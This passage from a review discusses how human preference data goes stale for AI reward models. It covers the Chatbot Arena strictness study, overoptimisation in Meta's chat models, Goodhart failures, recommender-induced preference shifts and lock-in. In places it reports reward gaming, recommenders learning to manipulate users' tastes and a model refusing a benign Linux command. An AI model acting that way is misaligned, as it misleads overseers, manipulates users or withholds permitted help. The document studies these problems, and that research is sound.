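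The second part of the study bears directly on AI training. Between rounds, the researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to match the first round's ratings, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that tuning to one round of ratings produced only a temporary gain. But the correction depends on a single repeated idea per person, whose scores were mostly noise, and the interval includes the original 0.29, so these data can't establish whether the tuning helped.

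### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena collects enough votes to reveal a slow shift that a study of 63 people would miss. Visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied the public log of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between fixed models, which were either dated versions that vendors promise not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or models whose weights anyone can download. They excluded 23 names that might have referred to different models at different times, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

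The four buttons separate a voter's threshold for an acceptable answer from their ranking of the two answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a voter who sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a quality threshold r. The voter presses "both are bad" if the better answer falls below r, and otherwise chooses between them. If r rises, the voter presses "both are bad" more often, but their view of which answer is better need not change.

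#### How the comparison works

The overall share of "both are bad" votes is a poor measure of how strict voters are, because Arena keeps adding better models. Suppose that in June voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a pair of weak models and 10% of the time for a pair of strong ones. If the site shows the weak pair 900 times and the strong pair 100 times, the overall rejection rate is 28%. In July voters become stricter, rejecting both answers 32% of the time for the weak pair and 12% for the strong pair, but the site now shows the strong pair 900 times and the weak pair 100 times. The overall rate falls to 14%.

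To avoid this problem, the researchers compared each pair of models only with itself. They fitted the equation

"both are bad" vote = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023 + error

where α(pair) is a separate constant for each of the 2,231 pairs. Statisticians call these constants fixed effects. They absorb everything that doesn't change about the two models, including how good they are, so that β measures only how verdicts on the same pair moved from month to month.

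The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average rejection rate of 17.1%. By August 2024, voters were 17.8 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of models than in May 2023. Across all models, the rejection rate rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

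The rise is also visible without the equation. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. One pair was gpt-4-0613 and Anthropic's claude-2.0, both among the strongest models of 2023.

#### Rankings in 2024 and before

The additional rejections replaced votes for a single answer, while the share of ties stayed level. The stronger model in each pair won about two thirds of the remaining votes for a single answer. From January to August 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

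The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it settled at four to six points below. Chen and colleagues point out that few people were voting in those early months, on a small set of models, so the fall may not mean much. It might also mean that early voters became worse at telling strong answers from weak ones, or cared less about the difference. Their evidence for stable rankings is strong for eight months but weak for the period before.

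#### Prompts, servers and buttons

A vote on Arena also depends on the question, and people may have started asking harder questions. The log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty. When the researchers adjusted for these, the trend fell only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-question English prompts it was 1.30. It was positive in each of the seven most common languages. The researchers also estimated that, under the usual assumptions, unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. Under a much less favourable assumption, the trend fell to 0.98.

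An unchanged model can still give different answers if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of replies. The researchers had no direct record of such changes, so they looked for models whose answers stayed the same length over time, and found only eight among the 40 they checked. The trend was 1.16 points a month on pairs of those models, 2.12 on pairs of models with downloadable weights, and 1.41 on dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions.

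The site's design might have nudged people towards the "both are bad" button. The public code for Arena's voting page shows 56 changes during the period, eleven of them large. The trend was 2.61 points a month when measured only within the periods between large changes, and 1.03 when measured within the periods between all 56 changes. Traffic surged and rejections jumped in the final week of the log, but the trend was still 1.56 points a month without that week.

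Chen and colleagues report 28 versions of the estimate, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. All but one are statistically significant. The exception comes from a small set of frequently repeated prompts, where the estimate is similar but very uncertain. Some of the strictest tests give about one point a month, so the true rate may well be lower than the main estimate of 1.71. One point a month would still add up to fifteen points over the period.

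#### The same voters and the newcomers

The rise also appears when each voter is compared only with themselves, so it can't come only from a change in who was voting, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later. The log gives each voter an identifier, and for the 24,508 identifiers with votes spanning at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. For the 1,292 with votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart, it was 2.30, with a larger margin of error.

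However, Arena derives the identifiers from internet addresses, so one identifier may cover a whole office or household, and one person may have several. The comparison is a good approximation of following individuals, but different people may have cast the two votes.

Newcomers were harsher too. Among identifiers' first recorded votes, those cast by people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair. These people had no earlier votes on Arena, so they presumably formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better assistants. They may also have been different kinds of people from the early arrivals, but the log has no information on that.

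#### Correcting for stricter voters

If voters became stricter about all models alike, a platform could measure the shift on some models and correct for it on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frequently judged models. To correct the votes on gpt-4-0613, for example, they measured how the rejection rate changed from month to month on all the unchanged pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from its votes.

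Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models had a significant rise in rejections, averaging 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

This is the best available evidence that frozen references (unchanged items that people judge again in each period) work. They worked here because the shift was common to nearly all the models. A shift that affected some kinds of answer more than others would be harder to remove. Arena's references were also looser than they could have been, because Arena kept the models the same but not the prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a platform could instead keep fixed pairs of prompt and answer, and ask people separately which answer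 is better and whether each is acceptable.

#### What the log leaves open

The study covers fifteen months, but 92% of its votes date from 2024. Half of the votes are on pairs that Arena kept in circulation for 2.1 months or less, so the long trend comes from combining many short, overlapping ones. The few pairs with at least six months of votes show a smaller rise, of 1.10 points a month. The general public may not have changed at the same pace as Arena's self-selected visitors. The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether voters kept getting stricter after that.

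The cause is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues favour an old idea from psychology, that people judge things against a standard formed by their recent experience, so better models make older ones look worse. The average quality of Arena's models rose along with voters' strictness, but it also rose almost linearly over time, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. They found no evidence that a single encounter with a strong model made people harsher on the next one, which would have supported the idea. They think a standard that builds up slowly would fit this result. They also can't tell whether voters demanded more or read more carefully and noticed more faults.

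### Which study separates what

| | Random inconsistency | Moved threshold | Changed ranking | Changed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Measures it, but mixes it with real change | Can't detect it, because participants had to pick a patient | Some evidence, from predictions that worsen over time | Excludes it by following the same people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measures it, with one repeated idea per person | Could detect a large shift; found no clear one | Tests only the weights on eight qualities | Excludes it by following the same people |
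| *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* | Averages it out over many votes | Detects it through "both are bad" votes | Detects changes in how often the stronger model wins | Mostly excludes it by following identifiers |

The closest thing to a test over several years comes from speech technology. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) took samples from many past contests, in two series, for software that produces artificial voices, and played them to listeners in one large new test. Within each contest, the old and new results were strongly correlated, which suggests that rankings of systems can last for years. But the correlation would have been the same if the new listeners had marked every sample a full point lower, so it can't show whether listeners' threshold for a given score had moved.

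There seems to be no published study in which the same people judged the same language-model answers again after a year or more. Chen and colleagues recommend panels that rate the same set of answers at intervals, which would also show whether Arena's trend extends to people who don't visit Arena.

### Stable rankings of models and changing tastes

In the Arena study, the stronger model of a pair went on winning about as often in 2024. The stronger model usually makes fewer mistakes, so the result is much weaker evidence about preferences for length, layout, tone and caution, where old preference data are most likely to go out of date. The study therefore doesn't show that relative preferences are stable, or that old data pose little risk to reward models trained on comparisons.

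Voters' tastes could change a lot without changing the pooled share. Suppose the stronger model writes the longer answers in half the pairs, and the weaker model does in the other half. If voters turn against long answers, the stronger model might lose five points in the first set of pairs and gain five in the second. Its overall share would stay the same, but a reward model that had learned to favour length would be wrong about both sets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share can hide such changes.

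Changing attitudes to refusals raise a similar problem. If both models in a pair decline the same requests, voters who have become less patient with refusals will reject both answers more often, and the ranking won't change. A developer would see a higher threshold in the data, although only people's view of refusals had changed. The researchers found almost the same trend (1.60 points a month) after removing conversations with a flagged refusal, so impatience with refusals can't explain most of the rise. But they did not test whether voters' attitude to refusals changed.

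The Arena log already contains some of the data needed for such a test. It has no answer text, but it records how long each answer was and whether the model refused. A researcher could hold the pair of models fixed and check whether voters' preference for the longer answer changed between 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues used length and refusals only to rule out other explanations for their main result.

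## How an out-of-date reward signal fails

Changes in people's rankings, their thresholds and the answers themselves affect a reward signal differently, and some do it almost no harm. Training also matters, because it pushes the assistant further toward whatever scored well under the old preferences.

### Old and new votes in one pool

Suppose a developer has collected comparisons for several years. The early votes make up 80% of the records, and in those, judges chose style A over style B 70% of the time. In the recent votes, which make up the other 20%, judges chose A only 40% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. A reward model fitted to all the votes scores A 0.58 points above B, while one fitted to only the recent votes would score A 0.41 points below B.

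Training makes the error worse. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.25) and equal starting odds, the tuned assistant uses style A 91% of the time, compared with 16% if the developer had used only the recent votes. The reward model would rank the two styles correctly only once recent votes made up more than two thirds of the pool. If tastes reversed suddenly after two years of steady collecting, reaching that share would take another four years at the same pace.

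The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem. Developers test a reward model on records they held back from the same pool, where a model that always prefers A agrees with 64% of the votes, the best possible result on this pair. That score would look normal, because *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) puts the usual maximum for such tests at 60% to 75%. But the same model would agree with only 40% of the votes from this year's judges.

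Son and colleagues reproduced this kind of damage with language models, using simulated drift. They labelled public datasets with one existing reward model for the early period and a different one for the later period. Training that ignored the dates did clearly worse than training that gave recent votes more weight. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but can't show how often such reversals occur in real datasets.

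### Stricter judges

If judges become stricter about all answers alike, training on comparisons is unaffected. Suppose every answer to a prompt now seems worse by some amount c. This changes no predicted vote and no loss, because only the difference between two scores counts:

[r(x, A) − c] − [r(x, B) − c] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The best policy doesn't change either, because the shift multiplies the weight of every answer by exp(−c/β) and rescaling removes that factor. This holds even if the shift differs between prompts, for example if people become stricter only about medical questions. The shift doesn't affect DPO either, because DPO uses the same difference. The harsher verdicts on Arena would therefore do little harm to a reward model trained on pairwise votes if they came from a shift of this kind.

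The cancellation fails if c is larger for one of the two answers. If people have grown tired of long answers in particular, the long answer loses more than the short one, and the ranking may change.

A stricter threshold can also change which comparisons produce a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stays constant only if the dropped comparisons would have favored that model at the same rate. A developer who discards "both are bad" votes could lose mainly the hard questions, where both answers often disappoint, leaving the reward model with the least data on the questions where it needs data most.

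Labels that record whether an answer is acceptable have no such protection. Suppose people accept an answer with probability σ(q − t), where q is its quality and t is their threshold. In 2023 the threshold is −0.85, and people accept an answer of quality 0 about 70% of the time. By 2026 the threshold has risen to 0, and they accept a better answer, of quality 0.5, only 62% of the time. A model trained on both sets of labels without their dates would learn to score the worse answer higher.

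Thresholds can also fall. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* cites research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. According to the paper, mixing standards from several periods adds noise if the developer wants labels to reflect a fixed standard, but it may help if they are supposed to follow what users now want.

Fixed cut-offs have the same weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta develops the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one step, called rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score passes a preset threshold. If people's standards rise and the threshold stays the same, answers that people would now reject still pass.

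A cut-off on Bradley-Terry scores is also unreliable because the scores have no natural zero. A retrained reward model may give every answer a higher score, and the old cut-off would then admit more answers. Scores are also hard to compare across prompts. Nie and colleagues found that they often reflect superficial features, such as length or the number of turns in the conversation.

Meta's team also trained classifiers on users' behaviour and used two of them to select training examples. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other whether they will give a thumbs up. Both are absolute judgements, so their meaning would change if users became harder to please.

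### Answers that the old judges never compared

Old votes can be unreliable even if nobody's taste has changed, because the reward model has to extrapolate from the short, faulty answers of 2022 to today's longer, sounder ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that optimising the policy makes its answers differ from those in the preference data, so the reward model scores text unlike anything it was trained on. This can happen within a single training run, so even new data may not cover the answers the policy gives by the end.

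*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measures how well reward models extrapolate by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference dataset and testing it on others. The table below shows how often the model picked the answer that the dataset's own judges preferred. HelpSteer3, from Nvidia, is the newest of the three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HelpSteer3 |
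|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 72.6% | 71.5% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 77.3% | 71.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 79.3% |

A reward model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data scores between 11 and 12 points lower on the HelpSteer3 judgements than one trained on HelpSteer3 itself. The drop is just as large when a model trained on HelpSteer3 predicts the 2022 judgements. The datasets differ in more than their dates, so the table shows that reward models transfer imperfectly, but not how much of the drop comes from age.

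### How training enlarges a change in taste

A simple calculation illustrates what happens when a developer trains hard on preferences that people no longer hold. Its assumptions are chosen to make the algebra exact.

Suppose each answer is described by a list φ of numerical features, such as its length, warmth and amount of hedging, and that under the starting model these features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The old judges' reward is the weighted sum a·φ, where a lists the weight they gave each feature. The current judges' reward is b·φ. Both weight vectors are scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle between them. At 0 degrees the two groups have the same taste, at 90 degrees their tastes are unrelated, and at 180 degrees they are opposite.

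The best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). For the old reward this gives

exp(−|φ|²/2) × exp(a·φ/β) ∝ exp(−|φ − a/β|²/2)

The spread of the features stays the same, but their mean moves from 0 to a/β, a distance of s = 1/β along the direction a. The KL divergence from the starting model (the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty) is s²/2, which depends on how far the mean moved, not on its direction.

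The current judges value the new policy at b·(s a) = s cos θ. The best policy at the same KL divergence would have moved along b and had a value of s. Training on the old reward therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the possible gain.

The angle θ also determines how often the old and current judges disagree. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model and judges choose without error, the two groups pick different winners in a fraction θ/180 of pairs.

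| Angle between old and current taste | Pairs on which they pick different winners | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 100% |
| 30° | 17% | 87% |
| 60° | 33% | 50% |
| 90° | 50% | 0% |
| 120° | 67% | −50% |

Suppose the old judges gave equal weight to soundness and length, and the current judges care only about soundness. The angle is 45 degrees, and training on the old votes achieves 71% of the possible gain. If the current judges instead dislike length as much as they like soundness, the angle is 90 degrees and the gain is zero, because the assistant's answers become sounder but also longer, and the two effects cancel.

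In this model, small changes in taste reduce the gain from training only slightly. If past and current judges disagree on a sixth of the pairs, 87% of the gain remains. The loss is s(1 − cos θ), so it doubles when training moves the policy twice as far. When θ exceeds 90 degrees, more training makes the assistant worse than the starting model, even though its score under the old reward keeps rising.

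Mixing in some recent votes helps, but the improvement isn't proportional to their share. If the old and recent tastes are 60 degrees apart and a fifth of the votes are recent, the fitted direction is roughly 0.8a + 0.2b, as long as score gaps are small. The policy then achieves about 65% of the attainable gain, compared with 50% when no votes are recent.

Real rewards are rarely linear. Few people want answers to get longer without limit, so judges who like a feature at first may come to dislike it as training increases it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that optimising a measure does relatively little harm when its discrepancy from the goal is normally distributed. But if extreme discrepancies are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated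 among the answers that score highest on the measure.

### Time and optimisation

Even a reward model trained on current votes can make an assistant worse through overoptimisation, which means training so hard against the reward model that its score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as an artificial judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised language models against these smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling).

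The imitation's score kept rising, but the judge's score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the judge's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and κ as constants that depend on the set-up,

judge's score = d(α − κd) for best-of-n sampling

judge's score = d(α − κ log d) for reinforcement learning

Larger imitation models had a smaller κ, so quality fell later and less steeply. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

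The artificial judge stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so all the lost performance came from reward models imitating it imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Out-of-date labels create such a gap.

Overoptimisation happens only when a model is optimised against a reward signal, whereas the signal can go stale just because time passes. If a developer deploys an assistant and leaves it untouched for two years, its overoptimisation doesn't grow, but its loss from staleness does if people's tastes keep moving away from the old votes. If the developer instead trains too hard on last week's votes, the assistant is overoptimised the same day, even though the votes are current.

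The two losses add up. For any answer,

reward model's score − value to current judges = (reward model's score − value to old judges) + (value to old judges − value to current judges)

The first bracket is the error of imitation, which optimisation enlarges. The second is the change in the judges.

Suppose α = 1 and κ = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, and the reward model's score rises by one point per unit of d. At d = 2, the policy's value to the old judges peaks at 1, while the reward model's score is 2. If current taste is 60 degrees away from the old taste, and the reward model's errors are unrelated to the change, current judges value the policy at 0.5. The score is then 1.5 points above the current judges' value. Overoptimisation accounts for 1 point of that gap and staleness for 0.5.

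Stopping at d = 1 would cut the overoptimisation gap to 0.25, but the value to current judges would fall to 0.375. Stopping early can't recover the value lost to staleness, because at every distance the current judges get half of what the old judges would have got. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also reduces overoptimisation, but it helps with staleness only if the judges have current tastes.

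### Whether a moving target is a Goodhart failure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers often divide such failures into four kinds, following work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

- Regressional failure happens when the measure only partly tracks the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
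- Extremal failure happens when the measure tracks the goal over the usual range, but optimisation pushes beyond that range and the relationship breaks down.
- Causal failure happens when the measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal, so raising the measure doesn't help.
- Adversarial failure happens when someone, or some system, deliberately games the measure.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of these. Extremal failure occurs if longer answers are better within the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Causal failure occurs if more informative answers happen to be longer, because making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. They think extremal failure is the main reason quality fell in their experiments. They expected no adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model.

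Failure caused by changing preferences may seem like a fifth kind of Goodhart failure, because the definitions of the four kinds treat the goal as fixed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* likewise defines the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, with no variable for time. The best argument for calling this failure extremal is that the old votes came from a limited range of dates, and using them today means extrapolating beyond that range.

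Gao and colleagues classify a failure as extremal when the reward model is accurate on the answers it learned from and unreliable on others. This describes the failure on new kinds of answers, but it fits a change in taste poorly. When people change their minds about the two sleep answers, the reward model becomes wrong about a pair in its own training data, even if optimisation never leads to unfamiliar answers. An extremal failure also gets worse as training moves further from the starting model, so stopping sooner avoids it, whereas in the angle calculation the proportion lost is the same at every distance.

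A change in taste looks more like regressional failure. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, the old reward equals cos θ times the current reward plus an unrelated part, which acts like noise. As in the simple case that Gao and colleagues analyse, the true reward always rises with the measured one, but by less. Collecting more votes averages out ordinary labelling noise, but more votes from 2023 would only measure the tastes of 2023 more precisely. The unrelated part also grows as tastes move.

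The four kinds of Goodhart failure already describe how a stale reward misleads training, so a fifth seems unnecessary for describing the damage. They don't explain how the reward became stale. Goodhart's own version of the law, which *Embedded Agency* quotes, concerns regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes". Tastes can change without that pressure, and Goodhart's law doesn't explain those changes. It becomes relevant again if the assistant itself changes what people want.

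### Evidence from deployed assistants

Overoptimisation has happened in a deployed assistant, and reward-model accuracy has dropped sharply on newer conversations. The harm from pooling reversed votes has appeared only in simulation. Voters on a live site became stricter, but nobody seems to have traced a fault in an assistant to that change. The claim that training enlarges a change in taste is supported only by argument.

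Most of the evidence comes from Meta's character chats. Nie and colleagues collected preference data in batches and, after each batch, trained a new reward model on all the data so far. The model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of September's comparisons from logged conversations, but on only 57.2% of October's, 55.8% of November's and 57.5% of December's. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its agreement fell from 60.8% in September to between 50.0% and 51.3% in the later batches, which is close to chance.

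A gradual change in taste probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy, because accuracy fell within a month and then stayed level, whereas a steady drift would have kept lowering it. The model trained on all the data up to December scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on every batch of logged conversations, including September's. If annotators had reversed their preferences on similar answers, a single model would have had trouble predicting both the early and the late votes.

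Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to annotation guidelines that they deliberately kept consistent. The drop more likely came from new conversations and answers, since each batch followed changes to the product and the model. But annotators who follow a constant guide may not reflect changes in what users like, so the data can't rule out such changes.

Meta also tested the effect of older prompts on real users. The team trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on engagement depth, which measures how much people use the chats once they have started, and 1.6% better on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use them. This supports keeping the conversations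 up to date, but the test didn't compare old votes with new ones, so it doesn't show whether the votes also need to be kept up to date.

The clearest deployed failure was version 12 of the chat model. The reward model for user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while the reward model for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Among users, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The share of answers with emojis had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce answers that the reward model could not score reliably. This is overoptimisation, which newer votes on the same kinds of answers would probably not have prevented.

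Lambert and Calandra describe a mismatch between reward models, which learn from a closed set of preference data, and the people who use the finished assistant. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They also mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI acknowledged had shown "laziness". Both are real faults in released models, but neither shows that the preference data was out of date. For example, a reward model that overvalued caution when it was trained would lead to the same refusal.

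## When the system changes what people want

Using a system every day may change what a person wants, an effect called an induced preference shift. The usual remedy for a stale reward model is to collect fresh judgements, but these may partly reflect the system's own effect on its users. Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each user sees.

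### Why a recommender gains from changing its users

Most recommenders are trained to maximise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Many are myopic, meaning they pick whatever the user is most likely to enjoy now, but a growing number use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why this long-term objective gives a system an incentive to change users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because the site has more material for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

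Suppose a user likes music documentaries and gives the site 5 units of engagement per session. The site has far more football clips, and a football fan gives it 8 units per session. Turning this user into a football fan would take three sessions of clips, each yielding 2 units. A myopic recommender compares 5 with 2 and keeps showing documentaries. A recommender that maximises the total over ten sessions compares 50 units from documentaries with 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62 from football, and switches to football.

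A recommender can learn to change people's tastes without any programmer intending it. Training favors whatever sequence of recommendations produces the most total engagement, whether it serves existing tastes or creates new ones. Myopic recommenders, which don't plan ahead, can also shift tastes because what people see influences them, but the shift is a by-product.

### Predicting the shift before release

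Carroll and colleagues want developers to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. They model users' choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry rule that covers more than two items. A list of numbers u_t describes a user's preferences at time t, a matching list x describes each item, and the item's value to the user, u_t·x, replaces the score.

They then train a neural network on records of what past recommenders showed people and what people picked. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far, and the choice rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to make its predictions match the recorded choices. To simulate a user with the trained network, the developer draws a list from the new recommender, samples a choice, adds both to the history and repeats. Doing this for many users predicts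 how the population's tastes would change.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could know the true preferences only in simulation. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the network on 7,500. The network estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change, even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong choice rule. It also predicted fairly well how preferences would change under a recommender that shows items at random. With real data, the method would work only if past recommenders had been varied enough for the network to learn from.

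### Safe shifts and the penalty

A developer who can predict how a system will change people's preferences still has to judge whether the change is bad. People's tastes change even without the system. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat a large departure from these as a warning, without trying to define which changes are good.

They compare the user's preferences with two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. The second, which they call the natural shift, is how the user's tastes would have changed if the site had shown items at random. Ideally, they would compare against a user who could see everything on offer and choose freely. Random lists are a practical substitute because they remove the recommender's control over what the user sees.

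To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take each item the user picked and subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the preferences the recommender produced. In the football example, a clip is worth 8 to the new fan and 2 to the person they were before, so each session adds 6 to the distance.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three values for each item the user picks:

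x_t·u_t + x_t·u_0 + x_t·u_t(natural)

Here u_0 is the user's initial preferences and u_t(natural) is what their preferences would have been under random lists. The formula allows different weights, but the experiments weighted all three terms equally. Suppose the user in the example would have kept liking documentaries under random lists. A documentary session then scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and a football session scores 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 even after the user has become a fan, so converting the user no longer raises the score.

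Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle, with most starting near the same point. Users at two other points choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The table shows the average total over a session history for each recommender when the researchers trained and tested it directly on the simulated users (oracle training).

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
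|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement and pushed users' tastes into one small region. The users' eventual choices had no value under their original preferences and negative value under the preferences they would otherwise have developed. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less.

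The penalty raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05, but this overstates the method's benefit because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The separate columns, which are more informative, show that its users chose things their earlier selves would also have valued, and that engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement may disagree.

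Real developers can't read users' preferences, so they would have to train and test on the learned network. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still did much better, with a summed score of 15.52 on the true preferences against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A developer relying on the network would have picked the better recommender but underestimated how bad the other was.

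Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded, and they note that this won't be the case in every setting. The penalty also doesn't distinguish manipulation from discovery. If a recommender introduces someone to cooking and they come to love it, the penalty applies just as it does to the football convert. Choosing between the old taste and the new one is a question of values, for which researchers have proposed several formal objectives.

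### Evidence from real feeds

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have on people's preferences. The field studies since then disagree. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites six randomised trials as evidence that recommenders create echo chambers, in which people repeatedly see content that agrees with them and their views harden. It also cites three studies with opposing findings, and one study from 2024 is on both lists. The two systematic reviews it mentions, from 2017 and 2021, reached no definite conclusion.

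These studies are only indirect evidence about whether feeds change people's preferences, because a feed can change what people see without changing what they would pick if they saw everything. To measure a change in taste, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different feeds and later offer everyone the same choices. Null results also need careful interpretation, because a feed that leaves people's political opinions unchanged may still change how long a video they will sit through.

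### The lock-in hypothesis

A recommender usually adapts to each user separately, but developers tune language models mostly on the pooled judgements of many people, so an assistant that influences its users may pull them all in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues propose that this creates a loop, in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn from people again. The loop could end in what they call lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and almost impossible to dislodge, even if it is false.

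#### The model

The paper's mathematical model has one assistant and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. Users combine their own measurements with the assistant's estimate, and the assistant combines the estimates of all the users. Each gives more weight to estimates with higher confidence, which is one divided by the variance.

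The number λ₁ is how far the assistant trusts each user's stated confidence, and stands for the strength of preference learning. The number λ₂ is how far each user trusts the assistant's. When all the users report their estimates, the assistant gains (N − 1)λ₁ times one user's confidence, and when it reports back, each user gains λ₂ times the assistant's. A full round trip therefore multiplies the second-hand confidence by

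(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

Nobody subtracts what they contributed themselves. A user hears their own earlier opinion from the assistant and counts it as independent support.

If the product is below 1, second-hand confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount, so the group becomes certain of an answer that depends on the random errors of the first few rounds. At a product of 1.1, fifty round trips multiply the early confidence by about 117. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group settles on a false value with probability one. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ reach the threshold when both are 0.1.

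The apparent ease of lock-in depends heavily on how trust changes as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the assistant averages its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the assistant more than themselves. Reward-model training is closer to this case, because the fitted score gap depends on the share of votes, not their number. Qiu et al.'s model also assumes that a true answer exists. There may be none for tastes in tone or layout, where the worry is instead that everyone ends up with the same taste.

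#### The simulation

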